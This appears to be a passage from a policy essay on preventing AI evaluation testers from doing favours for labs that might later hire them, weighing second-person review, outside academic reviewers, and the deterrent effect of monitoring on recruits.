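Having a second person check a tester's work makes favours riskier for the tester rather than less rewarding. In the example with no ban, leniency stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery rises from 10% to just over 20%. The check costs honest recruits no money and, unlike recusal and disclosure, also works on testers who have told nobody that they want to leave.

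The reviewers may also hope to work for the same labs, and they can't spot tests that were never run. An institute could bring in some reviewers who don't want to join a lab, such as academics with secure posts, and have them repeat a few evaluations from scratch. Labs might object to showing unreleased models to more outsiders. Reviewers could work on the institute's own computers under the same confidentiality rules as staff, though each extra person adds some risk of a leak.

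Close monitoring may also deter recruits. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' simulation, it deterred far more of them than a two-year restriction did. But officials in that model benefit from being lenient, so an institute could manage without some of the people it would lose, because they would be put off by having less to gain from doing favours.
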